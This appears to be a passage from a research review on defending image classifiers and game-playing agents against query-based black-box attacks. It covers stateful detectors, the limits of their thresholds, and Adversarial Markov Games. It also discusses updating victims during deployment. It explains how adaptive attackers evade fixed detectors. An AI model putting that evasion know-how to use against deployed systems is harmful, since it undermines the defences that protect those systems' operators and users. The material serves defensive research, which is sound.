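Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why tuning the threshold has limits. Suppose the detector flags two queries if the distance between them is at most τ, and M is the average distance between two ordinary queries. At most a share M/τ of ordinary pairs can be further apart than τ, because otherwise their average distance would exceed M. If the false-alarm rate is f, then a share 1 − f of ordinary pairs must be further apart than τ, so

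τ ≤ M / (1 − f).

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is at most about 0.1% above M, and any attacker who can learn from queries spaced farther apart than that will escape detection. The full theorem adds a factor for how much the detector's features distort distances.

This limit is probably a bigger problem in games. The image attacks work best with nearly identical queries, whereas a reinforcement learning attacker explores by varying its play and can learn from very different games. Ordinary games also resemble each other because many players use the same openings. A detector for games would do better to compare an opponent's habits across batches of games.

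*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight still catches almost all competing attacks on image classifiers, but that a randomised version of the paper's own attack evades it. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second check to reduce false alarms, because harmless queries, such as frames from a security camera, can also look alike. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the classifier's outputs during an attack depend on earlier ones, and they test for this. Their system caught up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, and it withstood Feng and colleagues' method.

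A 6% false-alarm rate is still high when attacks are rare. If one sequence of queries in a thousand came from an attacker, there would be about 60 false alarms for every attack. The second check also fits games poorly, because a human who is learning to beat a program adjusts to earlier results just as an attacker does.

### Adversarial Markov Games

These defences all follow fixed rules, so an attacker can treat them as part of the environment, like the fixed victim in the robot games. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework, Adversarial Markov Games, in which the defender can also learn. The attacker and defender take turns, each seeing only part of the situation, and ordinary users' queries arrive at random in between. When one side's policy is fixed, the other can train against it with PPO, as the original robot adversaries did.

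In their experiments, the attacker learns how to set the parameters of an existing attack and, if necessary, how to disguise its queries. The defender learns when to give a false answer. It keeps track of the last query k that it judged to be part of an attack, and chooses a radius σ. If a new query x satisfies

‖E(x) − E(k)‖ < σ,

where E again maps similar images to nearby points, the classifier returns its second choice of label instead of its first. The attacker gets no rejection message to learn from, only misleading answers.

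The attacker had to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label without changing the image much, using at most 5,000 queries. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts on small colour photographs. BAGS searches largely by random guesses, while HSJA estimates which changes will help the attack succeed.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
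| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed radius | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed radius | 93% | 85% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then frozen | Retrained against this attacker | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning (best result for the attacker) | 5% | 23% |

The fixed defence performed very well against standard attacks but failed once the attacker could learn. The side that trained last usually had the advantage. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the 91.7% achieved without a defence.

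Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that active defences, which change how the system responds, are necessary but fail against adaptive attackers unless the defences adapt too. They support the claim that active defences are necessary by proving that HSJA can find its best adversarial image when a classifier always returns its actual prediction. Training the network to resist adversarial images didn't stop HSJA, which still succeeded every time on the photographs.

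The evidence that adapting is enough is more mixed. On handwritten digits, HSJA succeeded 36% of the time against a frozen defence, and its best result against one that kept learning was also 36%. A defence trained against one attacker didn't always work against another. On the photographs, Feng and colleagues' version of HSJA succeeded 50% of the time until the defender retrained against it, which cut the rate to 5%. Half of all queries in these experiments came from an attacker, so the defender had far more attacks to learn from than a real service would.

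A game-playing agent could mislead an attacker by switching to its fallback policy whenever it suspected that someone was practising against it. The attacker would then gather experience against the wrong policy. But the agent may lose the game by playing a weaker policy, whereas an image classifier's false answers do harm only if they go to an honest user. An attacker who met the fallback often enough would also learn to beat it.

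### Changing the victim during deployment

An attacker's private copy becomes less useful if the deployed victim keeps changing. Goodfellow argues for such moving targets because one mistake is enough to ruin a fixed model. If a classifier mislabels a share r of images, an attacker finds a mistake after 1/r tries on average and can repeat it from then on. Over m tries, the error rate is therefore

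(m − 1/r) / m.

If an attacker tries random inputs until one is misclassified and then keeps repeating it, a classifier with a 2% error rate would get about 99.5% of 10,000 queries wrong. An attacker can also search for an exploit in a game and repeat it, and one who finds the exploit offline can win from the first game.

Tseng and colleagues suggest future work on a Go program that updates while adversaries are trying to learn an exploit. Some of their results are encouraging. Over their nine rounds of retraining, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them. After KataGo's developer first added looped positions to its training, Wang and colleagues needed another 1,155 GPU-days to make their adversary effective again, about half the compute used to train the original. Even then, it won only 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

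The updates would have to stay private, or the attacker could download each new version. The defender couldn't save effort by rotating through old versions, because the adversaries in the nine rounds generally also beat all the earlier versions of the program. If the program learned from its opponents' games, an attacker would have some influence over its weights and could use it to introduce a weakness.

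The biggest drawback is that a system that keeps changing is harder to test, because it can't be validated and then frozen. Goodfellow, who favours changing models, accepts that no one can yet verify in advance that a training method will keep producing reliable updates.

Each version would therefore need its own tests. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 1 percentage point takes about 10,000 games, and those games test the version only against known opponents. Checking for new exploits requires training a new adversary against every version. This takes only hours in the robot games, so daily updates might be practical. In Go it can take hundreds or thousands of GPU-days, so the defender would have to release most updates without a full check.

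It takes less work to keep the victim and the fallback fixed and update only the detector. A bad update could then cause false or missed alarms, but the agent would still use one of two policies the developer had already tested. The developer would need to test switches between them at many points in a game, since a new detector may trigger in positions where the old one never did.
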